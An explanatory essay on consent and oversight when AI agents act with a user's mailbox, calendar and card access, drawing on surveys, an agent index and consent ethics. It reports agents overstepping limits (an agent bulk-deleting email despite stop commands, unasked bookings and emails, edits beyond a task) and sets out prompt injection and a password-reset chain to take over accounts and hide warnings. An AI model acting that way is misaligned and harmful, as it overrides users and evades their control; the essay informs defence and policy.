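# Consent, oversight and individual responsibility when AI agents act on a person's behalf

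## What a person hands over when an AI agent acts for them

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions in digital systems toward a goal a person has set. It can send messages, buy things, and move or delete files. The model is nearly always a large language model, the kind of program that writes ChatGPT's answers. People use agents to keep up with email, compare prices, fill in forms and book travel. Most of these tasks require access to accounts that, until recently, only the owner and perhaps a spouse or secretary could open.

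### From answering to acting

A chatbot takes a question and returns text. Someone who asks it about Friday's trains to Boston gets a list and has to buy any ticket herself. An agent takes a goal, such as getting a seat to Boston on Friday for under $60, and works in a loop. The model picks a tool, which is any function the surrounding software lets it call, such as a web search, a calendar lookup or a payment form. The software runs the call and returns the result to the model, which uses it to pick the next step. The loop continues until the ticket is in the inbox, or until a built-in limit or the user stops it. Standing orders at a bank and mailbox filters also act without anyone watching, but they do the same thing every time, whereas an agent's steps aren't written down beforehand for anyone to review.

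People disagree about what counts as an AI agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products as they stood at the end of 2025, applies four tests instead of proposing a new definition. The product must work with little supervision, though it may still consult the user on critical decisions. It must pursue a broad goal without step-by-step instructions, which in practice meant making at least three tool calls on its own. It must be able to change things in the world, and it must handle vague instructions and unfamiliar tasks. The ability to change things matters most to the person handing over access, because an agent can do harm directly, while a chatbot's bad answer usually does harm only after somebody acts on it.

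Staufer and colleagues point out that ChatGPT Agent uses the same chat window for plain questions and for unsupervised action on websites, so users may not anticipate which request will have real consequences. Products also differ in how much control they give the user. ChatGPT Agent asks for approval before sensitive steps such as a checkout. Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in agent, ran through its task once prompted and gave the user little chance to steer it along the way.

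Estimates of how many people delegate tasks to AI agents vary by source. Ipsos (2026) surveyed 2,021 American adults in March for the research group Epoch AI. About half had used an AI service in the past week, and 9% of those had at some time used a system that completed tasks autonomously, or between four and five percent of all adults. The true share may be a little higher, because Ipsos did not ask the other half. The survey predates Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched in the United States and Canada in September 2026. Mark Zuckerberg told analysts that more than 10 million people had set up Muse accounts by 21 October (Veiga, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, 2026). The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* cites internal data from some weeks after the launch, when a little over 3 million people gave Muse at least one instruction a week.

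Results vary much more widely in surveys by companies with a commercial interest. In a June poll for a public relations firm, about 8% of adults said they use agents, according to *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them* (Rijo, 2026). In October, a survey by the fraud-prevention company SEON found that 68% of respondents used one every week, according to The Paypers' *SEON survey on consumer trust in AI agents*. Growth alone is unlikely to explain the gap, and many respondents probably call any AI assistant an agent. A cautious reading is that only a minority of people in the United States delegate to agents so far, but that millions have started within a few months.

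### Five ways of giving access

Ruth, a hypothetical garden designer, runs her business alone. Her AI assistant has access to her mailbox, calendar and payment card, and she wants it to answer enquiries, manage her appointments and buy an occasional train ticket. Each of these tasks requires a credential, something that proves to a service that a request is allowed, such as a password, key, token or logged-in browser session. Ruth can supply a credential in several ways, which differ greatly in how much additional access they give the assistant.

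The tidiest method is a token limited to named permissions, which large online services commonly issue through a standard called OAuth. The assistant sends Ruth to her mailbox company's own page, where she logs in and approves a list of what the assistant wants to do, such as reading or sending messages. The mailbox company then issues a token, a long string of characters that the assistant presents with every request. The assistant never gets her password, the mailbox company refuses requests outside the listed permissions, and Ruth can cancel the token in her settings. However, she can only choose among the permissions on offer. She may want to share only her clients' messages but have to share all of her mail or none. Cancelling the token also does not retrieve what the assistant's provider has already copied. Miriam Vogel, who heads the AI governance organisation EqualAI, repeats press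 reports that one tester of an assistant called Instinct received a summary of her inbox hours after she had disconnected the account (Vogel (2026), in *EqualAI CEO*).

Ruth could also type her password into the assistant. This works almost anywhere, including on sites that don't support OAuth, and it lets the assistant do everything she can do there, often including changing the password. Nothing in the login distinguishes the assistant from Ruth. To revoke its access, she has to change the password and end any open sessions.

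Ruth gives an agent still more access, and with less formality, when she lets it work in a browser where she is already logged in. After a login, the website stores a small file in the browser, called a session cookie, that identifies her on every later page. The agent can use every open session. Ruth may only want a train ticket, but if she is also logged in at her bank and the tax office, the agent can use those sessions too. Browser agents click, type and navigate as she would, and they read whatever is on the page, so outsiders can use the page to influence them. In an attack called prompt injection, somebody plants text on a web page that the model then treats as an instruction. Staufer and colleagues report that researchers found several weaknesses of this kind in Comet during 2025, including attacks that extracted data from connected services.

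Connectors are a newer way to give an agent access. The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, is an open standard that lets an agent use tools supplied by other programs, and 20 of the 30 products in the index supported it. A connector for Ruth's calendar would give the agent a list of actions, perhaps "find event" and "create event", each with a short description, and would pass the agent's choices on to the calendar. The connector still needs a credential, often an OAuth token or a key that it stores. MCP therefore relies on the other methods of access, and it adds another piece of software, possibly by an author Ruth has never heard of, between her and her calendar.

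Finally, she can give an agent control of a whole computer. The agent works from screenshots and moves the pointer, or it types commands to the operating system. If the machine is her own laptop, the agent can reach whatever her user account can reach, from client contracts to saved passwords. Some providers therefore supply a separate machine. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes a "dedicated secure computer with its own browser", which is a virtual machine, a simulated computer running in the cloud. A second system, Sentinel, controls what Muse can send to the internet and to connected services, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop*, and for purchases Muse can use a card number that works only once, so that shops never see the real one.

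Such arrangements reduce what Ruth exposes. A single-use card number is better than her actual card details in a chat window, and Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) adds that users can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period. But a separate computer protects only the information that stays off it. To be of much use, as SiliconANGLE observed, Muse has to connect to a person's email, calendar, financial, health and smart-home accounts, and these hold most of what there is to protect. Attackers may also still get in through the app on the user's own device. In September Patrick Wardle, a security researcher, showed that malware on a user's Mac could take over the assistant through a weakness in the Muse app. Meta quickly patched it, Vogel writes.

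### Who is involved, and what they do not know

Four parties have a stake in what Ruth's assistant does. Ruth is the user, who sets it to work and gives it access. The provider is the company or project that supplies the agent or the model it runs on. A service is an account, website or system in which the agent acts, here the mailbox, the calendar and the card issuer. A third party is anyone else affected by the agent's actions, such as a client who gets an odd reply or a restaurant left with an empty table. Third parties have not agreed to anything, even though they wrote most of what a mailbox contains.

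"The provider" is often several companies. Almost all the products in the index depend on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models, and many come from firms that have no model of their own. If Ruth's assistant sends a client the wrong quote, the fault may lie with the model, the agent company's instructions to it, a connector or Ruth's own request, and no single party sees all of these. The service may have no relationship with the provider, and some services do not want one. In autumn 2026, large American financial firms found personal agents operating in customers' accounts and said they would block any they had not approved.

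Three pieces of information tend to get lost between these parties. One is what the access allows. Ruth saw a list of permissions when she connected her mailbox, but it doesn't show what an agent can do with mailbox, calendar and card together, or what the provider has done to stop it. Even a diligent user could not always look this up. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information on each of the 30 products and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries.

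A person may also not know what the agent did with the access. Ten of the 30 products gave users a detailed trace of their actions. Twelve offered no monitoring of use, or only a notice when the user reached a usage limit. Mistakes can therefore go unnoticed for a long time. Vogel cites a public record of agent incidents kept by the security firm Manifold, which listed 59 since July 2025. Half took 70 days or more to come to light, and a security control had caught only 11. The record includes only incidents that somebody eventually disclosed, so the sample is very likely skewed, with small private mishaps missing. Ruth, for example, would not report a lost enquiry if she never learned that it had arrived.

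The services and third parties do not know whose agent acted, or whether it was an agent at all. Staufer and colleagues found that 21 of the 30 products had no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with AI. Six products identified themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser would. A client who receives a message from Ruth's address will assume that Ruth wrote it. A website that does detect an agent may still be unable to tell who sent it. Products have changed since the index closed, and some providers now do more, but all three gaps were wide when agents reached a mass public.

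### An old problem in a faster form

Delegating a task to another person can create what economists call the principal–agent problem. A principal, such as a house seller, gives a task to an agent, such as a broker, whose interests differ somewhat from hers and who knows more about the work than she does. The broker may push her to accept a low offer, because a quick sale suits him and a few thousand dollars more would hardly change his commission. She cannot easily tell, because she sees the offer but not how hard he tried to get a better one. The usual remedies are to tie pay to results, inspect the work, rely on the agent's reputation, and impose legal duties of loyalty with a penalty for breaking them.

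An AI agent earns no commission and holds no licence, so most of these remedies cannot work on it directly. They can work on its provider, which has its own interests. Meta, for instance, plans to charge businesses fees on the transactions that Muse handles, and shopping is already Muse's most common use, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*. Nobody can yet say whether these fees will influence what Muse recommends, but users would find it hard to notice if they did. An agent can also exceed its instructions when there is no conflict of interest. Vogel reports that the investor Jason Yeh asked Instinct to find open dinner reservations, and it booked a table, which left him with a $200 cancellation fee. A human assistant might have made the same mistake, but would probably have asked before booking.

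Speed makes such a misunderstanding harder to catch. In *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (2026), Huang recounts how Summer Yue, a researcher at Meta, gave an agent called OpenClaw access to her email. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she approved. The agent's memory system dropped that instruction, and the agent began deleting messages in bulk. She sent repeated stop commands from her phone, but it kept going until she shut down the process by hand. Each deletion was a normal operation for a mail program. Huang argues that people authorise a task in ordinary words, while the system checks single operations and the damage comes from their combined effect.

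Agents also work in many places at once. A secretary's mistake in the diary affects only the diary, but Ruth's assistant can misread one email and, while she is at lunch, move three appointments, pay for a ticket to the wrong city and write to the clients concerned. It also does this under her name. A broker or a lawyer normally appears as somebody's representative, so the other side knows to ask about their authority, but people who get mail from Ruth's own address have no reason to ask. The investor Katie Jacobs Stanton discovered this summer that Instinct had sent an email on her behalf without consulting her. She called the message innocuous, but its recipient had no way of knowing that she had not approved it.

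Lawyers and philosophers usually hold a person responsible for a harm only if she knew or should have known that it might happen, and had enough control to prevent it. Ruth chose the assistant and gave it the card, which is some evidence of both knowledge and control. But she may have had no way to learn what the assistant could do and no time to stop it, and how much blame she would then deserve is disputed.

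## Working out what access an agent is asking for

When Ruth connects her mailbox to the assistant, she sees a description of what it can do there, probably the only official one she will get. Suppose she uses Gmail. Google splits access to her mailbox into fixed permissions, which developers call scopes, and gives each a short description. The assistant's provider decides which scopes to request, and Ruth sees the descriptions of those. They are accurate, but each covers only one permission in one account, and an agent can use several permissions, in several accounts, one after another.

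### What each mailbox permission allows

Google publishes the whole list for developers. The table shows the levels that matter most for a personal assistant and the class Google assigns to each.

| Google's wording | What software can do with it | Google's class |
|---|---|---|
| "See and edit your email labels" | Create, rename and remove the labels Ruth sorts her mail with | Non-sensitive |
| "View your email message metadata" | See senders, recipients, subject lines and dates, but not the text | Restricted |
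| "Send email on your behalf" | Send messages from Ruth's address, without reading any | Sensitive |
| "View your email messages and settings" | Read and search all her mail, old and new | Restricted |
| "Manage drafts and send emails" | Write and change drafts, and send them | Restricted |
| "Read, compose, and send emails from your Gmail account" | Read, write and send, and also move messages to the trash | Restricted |
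| "Read, compose, send, and permanently delete all your email from Gmail" | All of that, and erase messages without passing through the trash | Restricted |
| "See, edit, create, or change your email settings and filters in Gmail" | Set rules for mail that has not arrived yet | Restricted |

How closely Google checks the provider depends on the class. Restricted scopes get the strictest review, plus a security assessment if the provider stores the data on its servers or transmits it. According to Google's *Examples of Common Issues*, reviewers also tell developers when they have requested more than their features need, so Ruth isn't the only person looking at the request. She may be surprised that Google treats a program that can see who has written to her as more serious than one that can write in her name. Many people would probably worry more about the second, because a bad email is visible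 and embarrassing, while reading leaves nothing for them to notice.

The wording also leaves things out. Software with permission to "read, compose, and send" mail can also put any message in the trash, and Google rules out only immediate, permanent deletion. According to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT connects two Google accounts, write access included* (2026), ChatGPT requests this permission for Gmail, along with access to calendar events and read-only access to contacts. Someone who connects ChatGPT just to find an old receipt therefore also lets it send mail. Anthropic's *Gmail* page briefly describes Claude's connector as drafting replies, summarising threads and searching the inbox, but the tools listed underneath can also send and forward messages, mark mail as spam, delete labels and create filters.

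Providers add their own settings on top of these permissions. In ChatGPT, a user may be able to choose "Always ask", or let the agent read without asking but have it ask before making changes. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* makes clear that these settings don't change what the service has granted. If Ruth picks "Always ask", the token OpenAI holds can still send mail, and only OpenAI's software prevents it from being used without her approval. That may be good protection, but it comes from OpenAI and not from Google, whose screen she read, and Gmail would still accept the token if OpenAI's software failed.

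### From permissions to effective access

Ruth needs to know the agent's effective access, meaning everything it can do by combining its permissions. In the mildest useful case, she lets the assistant only view her messages, but it can also open web pages, as most assistants can. She has never connected it to her bookkeeping service, which holds her invoices and her clients' addresses.

1. The agent searches her mail and finds a receipt from the bookkeeping service. The receipt shows that she has an account, and under which address.
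2. It opens the service's login page and selects "Forgot password?". The form asks only for an email address.
3. The service sends a reset link to Ruth's mailbox.
4. The agent reads the message, opens the link and sets a new password.
5. It logs in as Ruth and can do anything there that she can.

The agent never exceeds a permission. Ruth allowed it to view her mail and open web pages, and together those permissions let it control an account that appeared on no consent screen. The bookkeeping service may in turn be connected to a payment account. To work out the agent's effective access, Ruth would have to list the accounts she connected, add every account that someone with access to those could get into, and repeat until the list stopped growing. Because so many services let people regain access by email, a mailbox alone can add a large share of a person's online accounts.

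Many services ask for a second proof of identity, such as a code from an app on the owner's phone, which normally stops an agent from taking over an account through a password reset email. A code sent by email doesn't stop it, since the agent can read that too. Banks usually require more than an emailed link. Ruth might also notice the reset message, but if the assistant has the wider Gmail permission, it can move that message to the trash. With access to her settings, it can also create a filter that hides later warnings and keeps working after she cancels the token.

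An assistant that works properly has no reason to reset passwords, but it could still happen in at least two ways. Ruth might ask for last year's invoices, and the model might reset a password as the quickest way past a login page. Or an outsider might cause the reset by prompt injection, since anybody who knows her address can place text in front of the model by emailing her. Prompt injection also makes reading and sending much riskier together than apart. An agent with both permissions can forward her contracts to a stranger, whereas one that can only read has no obvious way to email them and one that can only send has no contracts to pass on. According to OpenAI's *Google app for ChatGPT*, eligible users can also set up tasks that start when a new message arrives, and can restrict these by sender or subject. Without such a restriction, outsiders would choose when the agent starts work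 as well as what it reads.

### How access changes after Ruth agrees

Even a correct list of effective access would go out of date, partly because the model picks its tools only once it has a task. According to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, Claude works out which tools a request needs and uses them. Ruth doesn't have to name the tools herself, but she consents before anyone has decided how her access will be used. A question about Thursday's appointment might lead to one calendar lookup or, if the calendar entry is vague, to a search of her mail and then her files as well. Her permissions cover both, and when she connected the accounts, neither she nor the provider could have said which would happen.

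A connector can also change after Ruth has approved it. The model chooses among the connector's actions by their descriptions, and whoever runs the connector can rewrite a description or add an action. The new text might be an improvement, a mistake or, if the operator is dishonest, an instruction to copy her data somewhere else. Unless her assistant compares the new actions and descriptions with the old ones and alerts her, nothing will prompt her to look again.

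The abilities of Claude's Gmail connector have changed a great deal, without any dishonesty. When Anthropic wrote *Using the Gmail and Google Calendar Integrations*, Claude could search mail but not create or modify it. Later it could write drafts, and then it could send mail, a change Schoon reported in *Claude can now send emails in Gmail, even without your approval*. According to one version of Anthropic's help page, Claude could see only details about attachments, such as their names. According to a newer version, it can open the attachments themselves. Claude asks before acting by default, but in Auto mode, which the newer version describes, it can send mail without asking unless an automated check flags the action as risky. Anthropic warns that the check can miss some risky actions.

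When a provider adds a feature, Google has a reason to show a new consent screen only if the provider needs a scope it doesn't already hold, though a user might expect one every time. The scope that ChatGPT requests covers everything from searching to sending, so OpenAI could add quite different features under the same grant. If a new feature does need a new scope, OpenAI leaves existing connections in place, but users may have to reconnect before they can use the feature. Ruth would therefore hear about changes more often if her original grant were narrower.

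An agent working in a logged-in browser inherits access without a list of permissions, and that access changes from day to day. If Ruth logs in to pay a tax bill, the agent can reach her tax account until the tax office logs her out. Many sites let people sign in with their Google account, so an agent in a browser with an active Google session may need only a click or two to enter them. It can also be unclear which account the agent is using. When Claude edits a Google document on the web, the pane beside the chat uses the Google account already signed in to the browser, which may not be the one Ruth connected. Anthropic has Claude point out the mismatch and offer to switch, which is a sensible precaution, but other browser agents may not do the same.

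### What users understand

Phone apps raised the same problem fifteen years ago. Anyone installing an Android app at that time saw a list of permissions and could accept them all or cancel. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues studied whether people paid attention to the list. They surveyed 308 Android users, recruited through advertisements inside apps, and watched another 25 in the San Francisco area install apps on their own phones. In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at permissions the last time they installed an app. The researchers asked the observed group to find a coupon app, without mentioning permissions. Of 24 people, four looked at the permissions, ten knew about the list but ignored it, and ten didn't know it existed.

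The survey also included a quiz in which each person saw three real permissions, drawn at random from a set of 11 questions, and picked what each one allowed. Only 3% got all three right, and the average score was 21%. An answer counted only if it included every correct option and no wrong one, and about half of the answers were at least partly correct. The errors suggest that people were relying on the headings. Permission to make phone calls appeared under the heading "Services that cost you money", and almost as many respondents thought it let the app charge their credit card as knew that it let the app make calls. In one version of a question about reading text messages, 38.5% thought the permission also covered email.

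Reading the list helped, but not much. People who said they had looked at permissions during their last installation scored 30% on the quiz, against 19% for the rest. Even the researchers got one question wrong at first. They wrote it assuming that the camera permission did not cover stored photos, and later discovered that every app could view or edit the photo library without any permission. A fifth of the users whom Felt and colleagues observed did know about permissions and understood them reasonably well. Android has since moved its most sensitive requests to the moment when an app needs them, so these figures describe an older system. But they come from a fairly easy case, because a coupon app did what its code made it do, whereas what an agent does with a permission depends on the task, the model and the text it reads while working.

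Research on agents is newer and tests consent screens less directly. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2025) reviewed 102 products marketed as agents. Nearly all retrieved information, but only 18 operated an interface or carried out commands directly. A buyer can therefore infer little from the word "agent" about whether a product will act on her accounts.

They then watched 31 people in the United States use two general-purpose agents, Manus and OpenAI's Operator, which has since become part of ChatGPT Agent. Each participant had 20 minutes for each of two tasks from a set of three: planning a short holiday, preparing slides for a talk, or deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development. The tasks were deliberately easy, and most participants completed them and liked the agents, but five problems recurred. Participants misjudged what the agents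 could do. The agents acted as if they had already earned users' trust, suited only some people's way of working, and produced more messages than users could comfortably follow. They also judged their own abilities and limits poorly.

For somebody looking at a permission request, the mismatch about abilities is the most serious of these problems. Ruth can't judge whether an assistant needs her whole mailbox if she is wrong about what it does with one. Asking the assistant may not help either, if it describes its own limits inaccurately. Most participants in the study by Shome and colleagues were not beginners with AI. Of the 31, 20 used generative tools daily or almost daily, and 25 had at least a bachelor's degree. But none of the tasks required connecting a personal mailbox, so the study can't show how people would have read the consent screen. Both products have changed since the study.

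Even professionals can have gaps in their understanding of the agents they use. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 more. All used agents, mostly for programming. In the survey, 73.0% said they fully understood what their agents did, but 62.6% also said they had doubted whether an agent was really taking the actions it claimed to take. These answers are compatible if respondents took "understanding" to mean understanding the result, and the interviews suggest that practitioners often did. Interview participants described inspecting changed files, logs and the model's displayed reasoning after the agent had acted. Several knew much less about how the agent chose its actions, when it would ask permission, or where their data went. One said he could not really perceive what sub-agents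 (helper agents that a main agent starts for parts of a job) were doing.

So the experts also understood agents mainly through what they could see. That works reasonably well in programming, where the product is text, a good tool shows every changed line, and a backup can undo most damage. It works less well for a mailbox, where Ruth can see the email her assistant sent but not the forty it read first.

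Of the 107 people who answered the permission questions, 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds. That is a good rule of thumb for source code, because reading a file can't break it, but a poor one for a mailbox, as the password-reset chain shows. Many respondents seem to have recognized the difference, since 58.9% said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information, which is the access consumer assistants tend to ask for first.

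Some interviewees had learned the limits of a permission from experience. One gave an agent access to an entire workspace and asked it to change a single project, but it changed others too. Although the permission worked as designed, this was overreach, an action that the agent is technically able to take but that goes beyond its task. Salerno and colleagues recruited through contacts and online communities and relied on what people said about themselves, so the percentages may not hold for programmers in general. If the sample leans towards people with strong opinions about permissions, as the researchers think it may, ordinary users probably understand them less well.

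### What a careful user could learn beforehand

If Ruth spent a weekend researching assistants before choosing one, she would find roughly what *The 2025 AI Agent Index* records for 30 products. Staufer and colleagues started with 95 candidates and kept those that met their tests for agency and also had many users, a large company behind them or a developer of some standing. For each product, they tried to fill in 45 fields, from its price to its emergency stop. Seven of the researchers divided the fields by subject, so that one person judged each field across all the products, and at least one other person checked each entry. They read documentation, websites and published papers, and opened accounts where they could, but ran no tests of their own.

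Of 1,350 fields, 227 stayed empty. Ruth could easily have found out what a product cost or what its maker advertised it for. The largest gaps were in safety and the agent's dealings with other websites and people. Staufer and colleagues found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the 30 products, and nothing about testing by outsiders for 23. Only four products had a system card, a published report on a system's risks and tests, that dealt with the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Developers were readier to publish evidence of ability than of safety, with task performance scores available for nine products.

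A report on the underlying model is a weak substitute for one on the agent itself. The model's developer may have tested it thoroughly, but an agent's behaviour also depends on the tools, memory and instructions that the agent company adds. A model that refuses a dangerous request in a chat may act differently when the request arrives inside an email it has been told to process. The amount of safety information available varied widely between products. The researchers found information in all eight safety fields for Claude Code and in just one for Manus, which was one of the two agents in the usability study.

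Asking the companies might not have helped either. The researchers sent them the entries and gave them four weeks to correct mistakes. Fewer than a quarter replied at all, and only four of the 30 made substantive comments. Ruth, a garden designer with one subscription, is unlikely to get a better response than a group from Cambridge, MIT and Harvard. Where a field is empty, the developer may still have run the test but kept the results private, or published them in a language other than English or Mandarin, the two that the index covered. This makes little difference to Ruth's decision, since she still can't see the results.

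Her ignorance therefore has several causes, which call for different remedies. She could cure some of it by reading. Google publishes what each Gmail scope permits, OpenAI explains that disconnecting a Google account does not delete existing chats or saved memories, and Anthropic lists its connector's tools. Reading these pages for an hour or two would correct the most common mistakes, including the belief that read-only access is harmless. It is fair to expect some of that effort from a person who gives an agent access to a mailbox, though the pages are scattered and sometimes contradict each other. One page of Anthropic documentation has described the Gmail connector as read-only, while the company's help page lists sending and forwarding, so a conscientious person who read only the first page would have been misinformed.

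Other facts are known, or could be found out, but aren't public, such as how often planted instructions get past an agent's defences, how many risky actions an automatic check misses, and what an outside tester found. The provider could disclose them, and a regulator or a large customer could require it to, as buyers already require security certificates. If a provider has kept such results to itself, it is hard to blame Ruth for not taking them into account.

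There are also things that nobody knows when she clicks "Allow". The provider can't tell which accounts her mailbox would unlock, because that depends on where she has registered and how each service handles a lost password. It also can't foresee which tools the model will use for a request she hasn't made yet, or what a stranger will write to her next month. Staufer and colleagues make a related point that test results depend on the tools and freedom an agent has in a particular setting, and the companies involved each control only part of that. Better disclosure would reduce the surprises but not eliminate them. The remaining uncertainty affects whether her click can count as informed consent. It is also the main argument for narrower grants, because a token that gives access to less limits the damage even when nobody foresaw it.

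## Judging whether agreement counts as informed consent

When Ruth clicks "Allow", she knows roughly what she wants from the assistant but has only a vague idea of what it could do with her mailbox. Whether the click counts as informed consent depends on the standard. The most developed standards come from medical ethics and European data protection law, but they were written for surgery and databases, and neither fits software that chooses its own next step very well.

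### The medical standard

Bioethicists usually divide informed consent into five elements: a person must receive a thorough disclosure, understand it, act voluntarily, be competent to decide, and actually consent. Beauchamp and Faden (1995), who describe these elements in *Informed Consent*, find the list useful for writing rules but don't think it defines consent. They distinguish two meanings of the term. In an institution, consent is any approval that satisfies the institution's rules, such as a signed form. In the deeper sense, consent is an autonomous authorization: a person intentionally authorizes someone else to do something, with substantial understanding and without others controlling her choice. A thoughtful 15-year-old can give this kind of authorization even if the rules don't recognize her consent, while an adult who signs a form without reading it satisfies the rules but doesn't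 give autonomous authorization.

Google accepts Ruth's click and issues the token, so she has consented in the institutional sense. It is less clear whether she has authorized anything in the deeper sense.

Her competence isn't in doubt. Disclosure is harder to judge. Beauchamp and Faden limit it to material information, meaning what a reasonable person needs to choose among the alternatives. Google's screen describes each permission accurately, but it doesn't mention that an agent with mail and web access can reset her passwords for other accounts, which a reasonable person would want to know before deciding whether to connect a mailbox.

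Ruth probably understands even less than the screen discloses, if she is like the phone and agent users researchers have tested. Philosophers disagree about whether such poor understanding invalidates consent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, some think it is enough to give people a fair opportunity to understand. Others accept the consent of a person who knows that her understanding is poor and goes ahead anyway. Either view could make many users' consent valid, but neither does so for a user who believes that read-only access is harmless, because she doesn't know that she is missing anything. The first view also requires the provider to have offered a real opportunity to understand, which is doubtful if it has published nothing about safety.

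Nobody threatens Ruth, and the all-or-nothing offer adds an option without taking any away, so her choice is voluntary in the usual philosophical sense. Consent also requires authorization, and she must realise that she is giving it. Many people click through a permission screen as just another step in setting up an app. Ruth does mean to let the assistant into her mailbox, so she authorizes the access, but it doesn't follow that she authorizes whatever the assistant later does there.

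### The European legal test

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company that relies on consent to process personal data must be able to prove that it obtained that consent. The consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, stresses in *Consent under GDPR* (2026) that consent is invalid if any of the four is missing.

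The test covers only the use of personal data, not whether an agent may buy a train ticket. According to the longer guidelines from the EDPB, a company also doesn't need consent for data it must have to perform a contract, so an assistant's provider might process Ruth's mail on that basis instead. The law also may not apply where Ruth lives. The test is still useful because regulators have worked through so many cases.

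Clicking "Allow" is unambiguous. But if Ruth lets an agent into a browser where she is already logged in to her bank, her consent is ambiguous for her bank account, because she never did anything to signify agreement about it. Under the guidelines, consent is not valid if a company infers it from someone simply continuing to use a website.

"Freely given" is stricter here than in medical ethics. The guidelines describe a photo-editing app that won't work unless users share their location and accept targeted advertising. Editing photos requires neither, so the consent is invalid, and the company can't defend itself by pointing to a competitor with better terms. By analogy, someone who only wants the assistant to find an old receipt shouldn't have to let it send mail too. The analogy is imperfect because sending mail is a power to act, not a use of data, but the objection to bundling is the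 same.

The hardest requirement for a click on "Allow" to meet is that consent be specific. The EDPB considers "improving users' experience" too vague a purpose, and "help with your email" is not much more specific. One aim of the rule is to prevent function creep, in which a company gradually does more with people's data than they agreed to. In one of the board's examples, subscribers let a cable network use their viewing habits to suggest films. The network has to ask again if it later wants to let others show them targeted advertising. An email connector that at first can only search mail and later gains the ability to send it has changed at least as much.

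"Informed" is the easiest condition to meet. At a minimum, Ruth must learn who controls the data, why they want it, what type of data it is, that she can withdraw her consent and, in special cases, a few other things. A provider could tell her all this without mentioning password resets.

### Agreeing to acts that nobody has chosen

Consent always applies to an act under some description, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. A patient agrees to a specific act, such as having her appendix removed, but Ruth agrees to something like "send email on your behalf". That description covers both confirming Thursday's appointment and forwarding all her contracts to a stranger, and nobody has chosen either act when she clicks to agree.

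*Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks an agent to find the best sushi nearby, check her calendar and book a table for the weekend. The agent has to visit websites she never named, use her location, read her calendar and change a record on a restaurant's server. She agreed to the dinner and perhaps to the calendar lookup, but not clearly to the other steps.

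Some of this is unavoidable in any consent. A surgeon makes decisions during an operation that the patient never heard about, but they all serve a procedure she could name. Blood donors in the United States come closer to Ruth's position, because federal rules since 2018 have let them approve future research without knowing which studies will use their samples. They still know that the samples will go to research, while a mailbox token has no comparable limit on its use.

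Asking the user about every step isn't a good answer either. In ITPro's *What happens to consent when the keys are handed to machines?*, Maurice Sikkink, chief technology officer of Stormly, says that a pop-up for each one would make agents almost pointless. He wants agents to stay inside a clearly defined boundary instead. Ruth can't foresee the assistant's acts, but she could understand a limit such as "one train ticket, up to $60, by Friday", including the worst that could happen within it. Her consent to that limit could be well informed, provided something enforces it.

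### Why a better notice isn't enough

When a permission screen leaves out too much, adding the missing details usually fails because of what Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, calls the transparency paradox. A notice that describes every flow of data, with its conditions and exceptions, is too long for people to read or understand, while a short one in plain language is readable because it omits details that often would have changed someone's mind. Ruth can easily read "This assistant can read and send your email", but to cover the password problem as well, the notice would have to describe accounts that Google knows nothing about.

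The cost of reading the long version is easy to estimate. McDonald and Cranor (2008), in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, worked out how long Americans would need to read the privacy policy of every site they visited in a year. For one person, the sum is:

time = number of policies × words per policy ÷ words read per minute

They assumed 250 words a minute, which gave about 10 minutes for an average policy of 2,500 words. With 1,462 sites a year, the total came to 244 hours, or 40 minutes a day, according to the ABA Journal's *Want to Actually Read Online Privacy Policies?*

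Ruth's assistant might involve seven companies: its provider, the supplier of the model, Google, the maker of a calendar connector, her card issuer, her bookkeeping service and a ticket seller. At the 2008 length, their policies would take her 70 minutes to read. Policies now seem to be much longer. NordVPN, which sells privacy software, puts the American average at 6,938 words in *Nine hours to read the privacy policies*. At the reading speed it uses, 238 words a minute, each policy would take about 29 minutes and all seven almost three and a half hours. If the assistant compares 20 hotels on 20 websites to find one room, Ruth would need nearly ten more hours to read those sites' policies before approving the search.

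These figures are rough because policies overlap and practised readers skim. But even at a tenth of the time, the reading would take her an hour, which is as much time as she hoped to save by delegating the task. She would also finish without knowing what the agent might buy, send or delete, because privacy policies describe what companies do with data.

Medicine seems to have escaped the paradox, because patients sign consent forms every day for procedures they couldn't explain. Nissenbaum argues that patients rely not only on the form but also on the doctor's long training, certification boards, professional codes and oversight by colleagues. She calls these supporting assurances, and argues that online agreements have to work without them.

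### When the agent consents for its user

Agents often encounter requests for consent on the web. In *Invisible Consent*, Saito, Kataiwa and colleagues (2026) studied how agents answer cookie dialogs, which ask whether a site may track its visitors. They ran 24,120 trials with browser-use, open-source software that lets a language model operate a real browser. The trials covered six models, four kinds of task and nine dialog designs, on mock websites that each opened with a dialog blocking the page. Some agents got no extra instruction, some were told that they must deny all cookies for the user's privacy, and some got a task framed as an emergency.

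Without privacy instructions, agents accepted cookies in 84.5% of the trials in which they explicitly answered the dialog. Telling them to deny cookies reduced this to 14.4%. The design of the dialog also made a large difference.

| Dialog design | No extra instruction | Told to deny all cookies |
|---|---|---|
| No decline button | 100.0% | 46.7% |
| Options ticked in advance | 98.7% | 37.3% |
| Manipulative wording | 98.6% | 12.1% |
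| Control | 92.0% | 5.2% |
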